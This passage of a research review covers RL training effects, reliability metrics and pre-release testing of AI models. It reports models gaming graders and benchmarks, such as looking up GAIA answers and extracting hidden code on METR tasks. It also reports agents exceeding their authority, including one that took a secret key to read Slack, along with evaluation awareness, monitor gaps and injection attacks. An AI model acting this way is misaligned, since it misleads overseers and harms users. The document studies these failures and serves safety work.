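Højmark and colleagues tested whether the grader's influence grows during RL only because later checkpoints absorb documents better. At four points in the run, they used trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, to set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, and to set those three against one another. Averaged over 14 tests, the grader's influence grew, but the balance among the other three changed little. Better absorption should have changed that balance too. The growth was uneven, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main programming tests.

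In a separate account of the work, OpenAI and Apollo Research compare such a model to one that learns to run right because its reward, a coin, is always on that side. The paper concludes cautiously that late checkpoints "may lie more" when they believe graders reward completion, and it notes that all the evidence for growth during RL comes from one run of one model family. The released o3 also had safety training that these checkpoints lacked.

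### Recognising a test

A model that adjusts its conduct to the grader might also behave better when it recognises a test. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI run. If awareness keeps rising late in training, an apparent improvement in conduct may partly reflect better recognition of tests.

If a model recognises 20.6% of tests, this need not directly distort its measured misconduct by much. A model that misbehaves 10% of the time, except when it recognises a test, would have a measured rate of about 7.9%. The distortion would be greater if the model also recognised tests without mentioning it.

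There is some evidence that models recognise graders without writing about them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled RL episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness that the model never wrote down. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic altered the internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the representation was affecting its actions.

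Counting how often a model mentions its grader can also miss a change in how the model responds to it. On tests designed to bring out reasoning about graders, the early and late o3 checkpoints both mentioned graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts. However, documents about the grader affected the late checkpoint far more.

Golechha and colleagues tried to trigger test recognition. They added different sentences to the prompt of an OLMo 32B model that had learned to hack. Sentences about evaluation reduced misconduct more than sentences asking the model to behave well. In one test, every transcript they found with explicit reasoning about being evaluated ended in good behaviour. The effects were small, and they tried only two models.

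### Rewards for honesty and other traits

RL can also improve conduct. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI wrote conversations that test 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risk. In one, a user asks about a medical study the assistant had cited earlier, and a good answer admits that the assistant can't verify the study exists. They trained a model on a mixture in which these conversations made up 5% of the data and ordinary RL data made up the other 95%. They compared it with a baseline trained from the same starting model with the same amount of computation, but only on ordinary data.

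They also varied the contents of the 5% and how they rewarded it.

| What replaced 5% of the ordinary RL data | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Conversations in many fields, with rewards for good traits | Better on 44 of 53 tests, significantly on 30; significantly worse on 3 |
| Health conversations only, with rewards for good conduct | Better on 17 of 19 tests outside health, significantly on 14; significantly worse on 1 |
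| The same conversations in many fields, with rewards for general helpfulness | No significant gain on any of 10 tests |

The last row comes closest to isolating the effect of the reward, because the conversations and the amount of training were the same. Rewarding good traits produced a significant gain on 7 of those 10 tests, while rewarding general helpfulness produced none.

Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. On the conduct tests, the refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9%, and in everyday conversations from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only answers in which neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

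Some of the improvement may also come from the model recognizing that it is being tested. Sixteen of the 53 tests used material from real users, which a model is less likely to recognize as a test. The trained model improved on 14 of these 16, but the average gain was only 3.6 percentage points. On the other 37 tests it was about 11.5 points, inferred from the overall average of 9.1. The difference could come from test recognition or from the two groups of tests measuring different things.

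The model also gained 7.1 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, even though the new conversations had replaced some of its ordinary training data. Better conduct might have helped with programming, but the gain could also come from chance differences between runs, which the error bars don't cover.

Good traits learned earlier may not withstand a flawed reward later. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports an experiment with GPT-OSS 20B models that had completed three stages of character training, which aims to give a model lasting values. The researchers then trained the models with RL on programming tasks that rewarded hacking. The models still learned to hack, as tests on separate programming tasks confirmed. OpenAI's model, by contrast, was still rewarded for good traits during RL, and its other training data was not designed to reward hacking.

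### Longer training or different rewards

Which way conduct changes depends largely on what is rewarded. Beigi and colleagues trained copies of a model from the same checkpoint, and the copies either kept hacking or nearly stopped, depending on the reward they received next. In OpenAI's experiment, changing the reward on 5% of the data affected conduct even though the length of training stayed the same.

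The length of the run determines how much of that change happens. Beigi and colleagues used the same flawed tests throughout training, and their model was mostly honest at step 100 and mostly hacking by the end. The o3 comparison probably shows a similar effect, but Højmark and colleagues could not separate the effect of length from that of content because they had no second run of equal length with different rewards. They did find that extra training with a flawed reward had an effect like that of the later o3 steps. In GPT-OSS 120B, reward-hacking RL raised the grader's influence on a simple style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, it raised that influence only from 2 to 15 points, so the effect also depends on the starting model.

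More RL may also make conduct harder to change. When Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, a model without any RL lost 0.36 points on a general test of misalignment, scored from 0 to 1. A model whose RL had included rewards for good traits lost only 0.08. They caution that the comparison can't separate the effect of the trait rewards from that of RL in general. If RL itself entrenches behaviour, a long run with a flawed grader could make bad conduct as persistent as good conduct.

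A shorter RL run gives a model less time to discover and reinforce a hack, but stopping early can also leave a hack in place. If Beigi and colleagues had released their model at step 180, it would have hacked in 40% of attempts. Most of that behaviour disappeared after twenty more steps of training with the complete tests. To get the same result, a developer would need to notice the hacking, write better tests and leave time for the extra steps.

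## Measurements of reliability in released models

People outside a laboratory usually get only the finished model, with no checkpoints and little information about its training. They can still test its reliability by repeating a task, rewording the instructions, breaking its tools or asking how confident it is. Researchers who do this find that newer models solve many more tasks than older ones but are only somewhat more reliable. How far reliability lags behind capability depends a good deal on how researchers measure reliability.

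### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Engineers who certify aircraft or nuclear reactors require more than a good average as proof that a system is reliable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, surveyed the standards of several such industries and found the same four concerns under different names. They turned these into twelve metrics for AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

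| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in the same proportions |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same sequence |
| Consistency | Resources | How little the cost and time vary between runs |
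| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool interfaces change, divided by normal accuracy |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a solved task got higher confidence than a failed one |
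| Predictability | Brier score | The overall error in stated confidence |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations were when they occurred |

An agent can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. For example, an agent that solves 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Its discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing. The Brier score is 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so poor calibration and poor discrimination both lower it.

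The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out and report it separately because the violations that matter most are rare. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its average severity, so an agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time still gets 0.99. If its other three scores were all 0.80, including safety would raise its average to about 0.85. They suggest treating any decline in safety as disqualifying.

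*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), by other researchers, extends the scheme by adding recoverability and governability for agents that act on outside systems or keep memory between tasks.

### Succeeding every time

The formula for outcome consistency is:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent solved the task. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, which equals p^k if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p. The table compares p and pass^k with pass@8, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts.

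| Chance of success per attempt | Outcome consistency | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | Practically 0% | 57% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 43% | Practically 100% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 92% | Practically 100% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 100% |

An agent that succeeds nine times in ten will succeed on eight attempts in a row less than half the time. Outcome consistency treats success and failure alike, so an agent that nearly always fails scores as well as one that nearly always succeeds. That makes it useful for separating consistency from skill, but pass^k is more useful to a user who wants the work done.

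Like pass@k, pass^k depends on how failures are spread across tasks. An agent that always solves 90% of tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 90%, compared with 43% for an agent that has an independent 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Users of the first agent can also learn which tasks not to give it.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, which slightly inflates the consistency scores of unsteady agents. Five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, so a task with a true success rate of 50% gets an outcome consistency of 0.2 on average instead of 0. An earlier version of the formula made scores too low by giving zero to every task whose runs didn't all have the same outcome. Rabanser and colleagues corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake, so outcome-consistency scores from the February 2026 preprint are not comparable with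 the current ones.

### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about 24 months, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where an agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

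Besides the five ordinary runs, the tests for each agent included five rewordings of every instruction, tools that failed with a probability of 20%, and changes to the format of data and tool interfaces. Each agent rated its own confidence after finishing. Another model, GPT-4o, read the records and judged violations.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability rose a little on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The table averages agents' scores from the leaderboard of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, separately for the six most accurate agents and the other nine.

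| Measure | Six most accurate agents | Other nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 42% |
| Overall reliability | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Calibration | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Discrimination | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Compliance | 0.97 | 0.88 |

An agent would have an outcome consistency of 0.79 over five runs if it got the same result every time on about three quarters of the tasks and had a 50% chance of success on each run of the rest. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, ranked third for reliability. Its discrimination was 0.54, so its confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

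Reliability scores rose less than accuracy scores partly because most agents already coped well with broken tools and changed formats, which left their robustness scores little room to rise. It may be fairer to compare how far each score falls short of perfect. That shortfall is 57% smaller in the stronger group for accuracy and about 40% smaller for reliability. Reliability still lags by this measure, but the gap is smaller than in the raw scores.

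Progress was also uneven across the metrics. Calibration improved most, especially in Claude models. Still, nine of the 15 agents had a Brier score (here, higher is better) below 0.75, the score an agent would get by always reporting 50% confidence. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. They handled real tool failures well, yet several lost accuracy on reworded GAIA questions. On GAIA, a slightly different reading can lead an agent to a different web search, while τ-bench allows only a narrow set of valid actions.

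Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can approach a task in more ways. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, though their reliability improved less than their accuracy. Violations were rarer in the newest models. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

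The tracker's latest additions were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. While preparing these results, the team found that agents could open a folder containing GAIA's correct answers, and that some agents went directly to websites hosting copies of the benchmark. The team blocked access to both. An agent that looks up answers can be accurate and consistent without having the skill the task was meant to test.

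### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known figure, the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds in half its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. METR runs each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve shows an 80% success rate.

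Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. To see how odd this is, suppose that a model had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its success rate would then be:

success = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the task length and h is the 50% horizon. With h at 289 minutes, success would fall to 80% at 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 80% horizon. METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so the odds of success are (h/t)^β, and the two measured horizons imply a β of about 0.58. The table compares the two curves.

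| Task length | METR's curve, rebuilt from the two horizons | Constant chance of failure per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 minutes | 94% | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 93 minutes | 66% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 28% | 3% |

Opus 4.5 failed more short tasks than a constant error rate would explain, given how well it did on long ones. This is most likely because tasks of the same length need different skills. A model can work for hours without accumulating errors if it has the skills a task needs, but it fails even a short task that requires a skill it lacks. If this explanation is right, the low 80% horizon reflects capability gaps at least as much as random errors.

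A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* noted that the model solved about a quarter of the tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours but about half of those lasting 4 to 16 hours. The shorter group consisted mostly of cybersecurity tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports uneven results for GPT-5. On tasks close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

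Six runs are too few to show that GPT-5 always succeeds on a task, because a model with a 90% chance of success will pass all six 53% of the time. If GPT-5 did always succeed on the tasks it passed in all six runs, it would complete at least a third of these tasks eight times in a row, compared with 0.4% if each attempt were a coin toss.

The size of the gap in Opus 4.5 is uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the lower end, a constant chance of failure would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, close to the 27 minutes that METR measured. According to the same LessWrong discussion, only 14 tasks in the set took between 1 and 4 hours.

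### METR's warnings and later figures

The 80% horizon, previously near half an hour, had reached about 4 hours by early 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, according to a chart in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. This growth is compatible with a general stagnation in reliability because METR and the Princeton team measure different things. If a model's success rate on half-hour tasks rises from 80% to 95%, METR counts that as progress at a high level of reliability. The Princeton metrics are designed to remove the effect of accuracy, so the same improvement may barely change them.

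METR has not estimated a 99% horizon, so it cannot confirm its expectation. Doing so would take many more tasks, mostly very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A 99% horizon would be more useful to someone planning to leave an agent unsupervised.

The longest horizons are now too uncertain to compare closely. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task set has few very long tasks and that estimates of how long humans need for those are more often guesses. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

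Cheating has made the figures even harder to interpret. When testing GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software for running agents. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such attempts.

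In November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models kept improving quickly on some tasks but were weaker where the work required judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

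### Results from everyday work

METR's tasks are better defined than most jobs, with clear instructions and a result that software can check. OpenAI has measured its agents on its own researchers' work, which may lack either of these. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take 4 to 8 hours.

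These figures show the same slow decline with length. If the chance of failure per minute were constant, doubling a task's length would square its success rate, so 46% would fall to 21%, but the actual rate was 35%. The kind of work mattered more than the length. Agents succeeded in 79% of attempts at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Researchers may also have given agents only the long tasks that looked manageable, which would make the decline look slower than it is.

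Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He compares these with the horizons a general capability index would predict on METR's tasks, which are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference in speed would still leave a gap of three to four times, which is consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

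### Explanations for the lag

None of these comparisons includes how long the models were trained. To connect reliability with short training, a researcher would need each model's token count, learning-rate schedule and number of RL steps. Developers do not publish comparable figures for the models in the Princeton study. Model size, training data and reasoning methods also changed between generations. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for better calibration, but could not confirm this because the training is proprietary.

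Some of the inconsistency may not come from training. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero where they could. Answers still varied because of rounding differences in the hardware and changes in server load. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so the team ran them at their providers' default settings, which may have made their answers more random. Since these are mostly the newer models, the comparison could understate how much consistency has improved.

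Training rewards offer another explanation that doesn't depend on length. In the simplest form of RL, a developer maximises the average reward, so raising one task's success rate from 50% to 60% counts as much as raising another's from 90% to 100%. But the first improvement raises the chance of eight successes in a row by about 1 percentage point, while the second raises it by 57.

GRPO adds to this because a group of attempts that all succeed gives no training signal. At a 90% success rate, this happens in 43% of groups of eight. Chen and colleagues' gating method goes further by skipping problems that the model already solves at least half the time, so it doesn't train the model to solve them more reliably.

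Average rewards can't be the full explanation, though. In Chen and colleagues' long training run with more ordinary rewards, the model came to solve most of its training problems nearly every time. More RL can therefore make a model succeed more consistently, at least on problems it was trained on. With a shorter run, the model would have solved more of those problems only some of the time.

This suggests how short training could make a model unreliable. As a model learns a task, its success rate may climb from 10% through 50% to 90%, while outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0 and then recovers. Stopping training near the 50% point leaves the model at its most erratic on that task. But a fully trained model can be just as erratic on a task that is slightly too hard for it, and five runs of the finished model can't distinguish the two cases. Repeating the Princeton tests on successive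 checkpoints of an open model could, particularly if each checkpoint came from a branch that had completed its learning-rate decay. With more steps of the same training, the model would become reliable on the erratic tasks if short training were the cause, but would change little if the tasks were too hard.

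## How developers test for gaps and dependability before release

Developers have checkpoints that outsiders lack, so they can test for gaps and unreliable behaviour during training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that the policies it compares typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. Every kind of test misses something, and the most serious faults are often too rare to show up in a small number of trials.

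### Checkpoint scores during training

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the electronics company Xiaomi, describes this early testing in detail. Xiaomi trained two models with RL, mostly on programming tasks, and tested checkpoints during training. On DeepSWE, a set of long software-development tasks, MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and the smaller Flash model's score rose from 48.7 to 65.7.

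The scores fluctuated between checkpoints, and some of that is probably noise. If a model with a 65% success rate makes three independent attempts at each of 100 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so two equally good checkpoints could easily differ by 5 points. A developer who releases the highest-scoring checkpoint will tend to pick one that scored high partly by chance, and should test it again on other tasks.

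Checkpoint tests can also show whether a skill works outside the conditions of training. An agent acts through a harness, the software that gives it instructions and runs its tools. Xiaomi trained a model with four simple harnesses and tested its checkpoints with three others. Average success with the unfamiliar harnesses rose from about 50% to 66%, and the difference in success between familiar and unfamiliar harnesses shrank. If scores had risen only with the familiar harnesses, the model would have had a capability gap that Xiaomi couldn't see from its training results.

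A model can have an internal problem that doesn't show up in its benchmark scores. In most layers of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a router sends each token to eight of 384 experts, which are separate groups of parameters. When Xiaomi let RL change the router, the share of experts in the layer Xiaomi examined with less than a tenth of the average load rose from 0.5% to 22% within 20 steps. Putting the original router back into the step-20 checkpoint restored the balance but did not change benchmark performance, so the scores alone would probably not have revealed the problem. Xiaomi then kept the router fixed during RL.

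### Audits of what agents did

A benchmark score doesn't show how an agent earned it, so Xiaomi also audited the agents' recorded actions. The audit began before the main run, when a coding agent attempted each programming task four times and an auditing agent compared the solutions with the task description. The tests were probably incomplete if they passed a solution that looked wrong, and probably too strict if they failed one that looked right.

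Another agent searched the training environments for ways to cheat, such as a copy of the answer left in a cache. Xiaomi removed the leaks and repeated the search until the agent found no successful exploit in any environment.

Models can find new shortcuts as they train, so Xiaomi kept auditing recorded attempts during the run. On many of the programming tasks, a grading model also compared successful and failed attempts and set the reward to zero when it confirmed a hack. Confirmed reward hacking stayed below 2% throughout both models' final runs.

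That is a low rate but not a small number. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts, and 2% of those is 500. The figure also covers only the hacks that Xiaomi's own system confirmed. Leaving false alarms aside:

confirmed share = true share × fraction of hacks that the audit catches

If the audit caught half the hacks, a confirmed share of 2% would mean a true share of 4%. A hack the grader misses also keeps its full reward, so continued RL could favour hacks the grader can't detect.

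Audits can also find poor work that falls short of reward hacking. In programming runs without the grading model, Xiaomi found that models increasingly suppressed errors and loosened validation to pass the tests. With the grading model, they tended to make smaller, more precise changes.

OpenAI also monitors its training runs, mainly for unauthorised access, data theft and destructive actions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the system. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activations at every token it generates, and automated investigators then examine anything suspicious. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false before they should pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated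 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. An agent can do a great deal in an hour, so this system may limit the damage from a failure without preventing it.

### Scores for separate skills

Once training ends, the developer can test the candidate model on many skills separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, reports uneven results even within one subject. Astra scored 55.8% on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, well above OpenAI's threshold of 31%, which approximates the 80th percentile of experts. On open-ended questions about errors in laboratory protocols, it scored 41.4%, below the 80th-percentile expert score of 54%. Averaging the two results would hide this contrast, though the tests' different answer formats may explain part of it.

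A model can score low on a test because it refuses questions it could answer. On a third laboratory test, Astra scored 63.3%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90.0%. The model's ability probably lies between these figures, so the apparent capability gap may partly be an effect of safety training.

A faulty test can also produce wrong scores. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health benchmarks because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

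### Regression tests against the previous model

Developers run the same tests on the old and new models to find skills that got worse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives results for four successive models on deliberately difficult requests. The table shows, for six of the eight categories, the percentage of responses that did not break OpenAI's content rules. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from GPT-5.3.

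| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent crime | 90.7 | 94.7 | 92.7 | 95.7 |
| Extremism | 100 | 98.1 | 100 | 94.3 |
| Hate | 92.3 | 85.2 | 90.4 | 82.7 |
| Gore | 84.4 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 70.3* |
| Sexual content | 93.2 | 94.0 | 85.7 | 80.6* |
| Sexual content involving minors | 92.4 | 90.8 | 84.5 | 81.0 |

OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which ignores requests that both models handled equally well and counts only those where they differed. If b requests went from safe to unsafe and c went the other way, the probability of a split at least this uneven, when the models are really equally safe, is:

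p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c), for i from 0 to the smaller of b and c

If 15 responses became unsafe and 5 became safe, p is 0.04, which is significant at the usual 5% level. If 30 became unsafe and 20 became safe, the net loss is still 10 safe responses, but p is 0.20. The second result could easily be chance, because so many responses changed in both directions.

GPT-5.5 Instant improved on factual accuracy and on most of the health tests, so a developer who looked at overall quality could have missed its declines in two safety categories. OpenAI released the model with an additional filter for graphic sexual content.

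A fall that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The score for hate fell by 7.7 points. Detecting a fall of that size with 80% probability would take about 300 requests per model if the models received different requests, and somewhat fewer if they received the same ones. Testing eight categories also creates up to a one in three chance that at least one score will seem to have changed significantly when none has.

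Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a slow decline. The score for sexual content involving minors fell with every release in the table, by 11.4 points in total, yet OpenAI found no significant change between the latest release and the one before it. A developer can guard against this by also comparing each new model with the same older model.

Regressions can stop a release. OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to exceed its authority, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further RL runs, so it evidently judged that the problem could be fixed after pretraining.

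### Red-teaming and tests of conduct

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model fail. Old attacks are useful for regression tests, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes testing Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. These tests favour a new model if its developer has trained it to resist the same attacks. OpenAI checked for this by producing half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks with an automated attacker that it had not used to generate training data.

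The result also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, used 1,810 attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 8.5% over 15 attempts would correspond to 0.6% per attempt. A developer who tested each attack once would see a much lower success rate than a persistent attacker would achieve.

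OpenAI also tested whether Astra would stay within its authority when something blocked its work. These results are for the highest reasoning setting.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol failed | GPT-6 Astra failed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a refusal from an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Respecting an access warning in a workplace task | 64% | 19% |
| Leaving a server outside the assigned task alone | 55.4% | 0% |

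All three tests measure similar conduct, but Astra's failure rate ranges from 0% to 19%. A developer who ran only the first or last test might conclude that the model never oversteps. OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so the model can't have trained on them. OpenAI cautions that Astra could still overstep in real use even though it had no failures in the server test.

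### Replaying realistic work

Tests like these find only the failures that somebody thought to look for. To search more widely, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its programming agent. It kept the earlier turns of each conversation fixed and had Sol and Astra each write a new final turn. Another model simulated the responses of software tools and could run code in a reconstructed workspace.

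A monitor then rated each turn for misconduct on a scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Severity 4 means the action was part of a broader misaligned plan.

| Severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| 3 | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
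| 4 | None | None |

If the flags are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in severity-3 flags runs from about 30% to 69%. The reduction is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

The replay exposed failures that would be hard to plan a test for. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Flags for credential searches became more common even though total flags fell. However, there were only 34 severity-3 flags across 11 categories of misconduct, too few for OpenAI to reliably compare the two models on most kinds of serious failure.

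Replaying only the last turn misses problems that build up through a model's own earlier decisions. The simulation was also imperfect. A judging model asked to pick the real recording from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. The tasks came from OpenAI employees, whose work differs from that of the company's customers.

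Part of the drop in flags from Sol to Astra could be because the monitor missed more of Astra's misconduct. OpenAI judged misconduct from the model's written reasoning, and it reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's reasoning generally gives monitors less evidence than Sol's. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical review on LessWrong, goes further and argues that flag counts from everyday tasks can't support broad claims about a model's alignment.

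Limited real use can reveal faults that a replay would miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving employees limited access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures and improved the model's training and monitoring before restoring limited access.

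### How many trials are enough

If a model has a failure rate of p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out |
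|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 54,000 | 0.0056%, or 1 in 18,000 |

The last row applies to severity 4 in the Codex replay but not to severity 3, where Astra had 34 flags. If a company ran a million similar tasks a day, a failure rate of 1 in 18,000 would still produce about 55 failures daily. The bound also assumes the monitor catches every case. If it caught only half, the test would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 9,000.

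Comparing two models requires more trials than showing that a failure is uncommon. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of trials per model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference between equally good models. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a difference that exists, at 80%. For rates of 2% and 1%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 trials for each model.

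| Failure rates to tell apart | Trials per model |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | About 200 |
| 2% and 1% | About 2,300 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | About 23,500 |
| 0.135% and 0.063%, as in the Codex replay | About 30,000 |

OpenAI's replay was therefore large enough to detect that severity-3 flags had halved. A test of 1,000 tasks would most likely have found one flag or none for Astra and one or two for Sol, and OpenAI could have learned almost nothing from so few flags.

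Repeated attempts at the same task provide less information than the formula assumes, because a model tends to pass or fail the same tasks each time. If there are m attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between their results, then:

effective number of trials = total trials / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

If a model attempts each of 230 tasks ten times and the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5, the 2,300 trials provide only about as much information as 420 independent ones. Developers looking for rare failures should therefore usually use extra trials to test new tasks. Repetition is still the only way to measure consistency on a given task, which requires separate reliability metrics.

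### Outside evaluators

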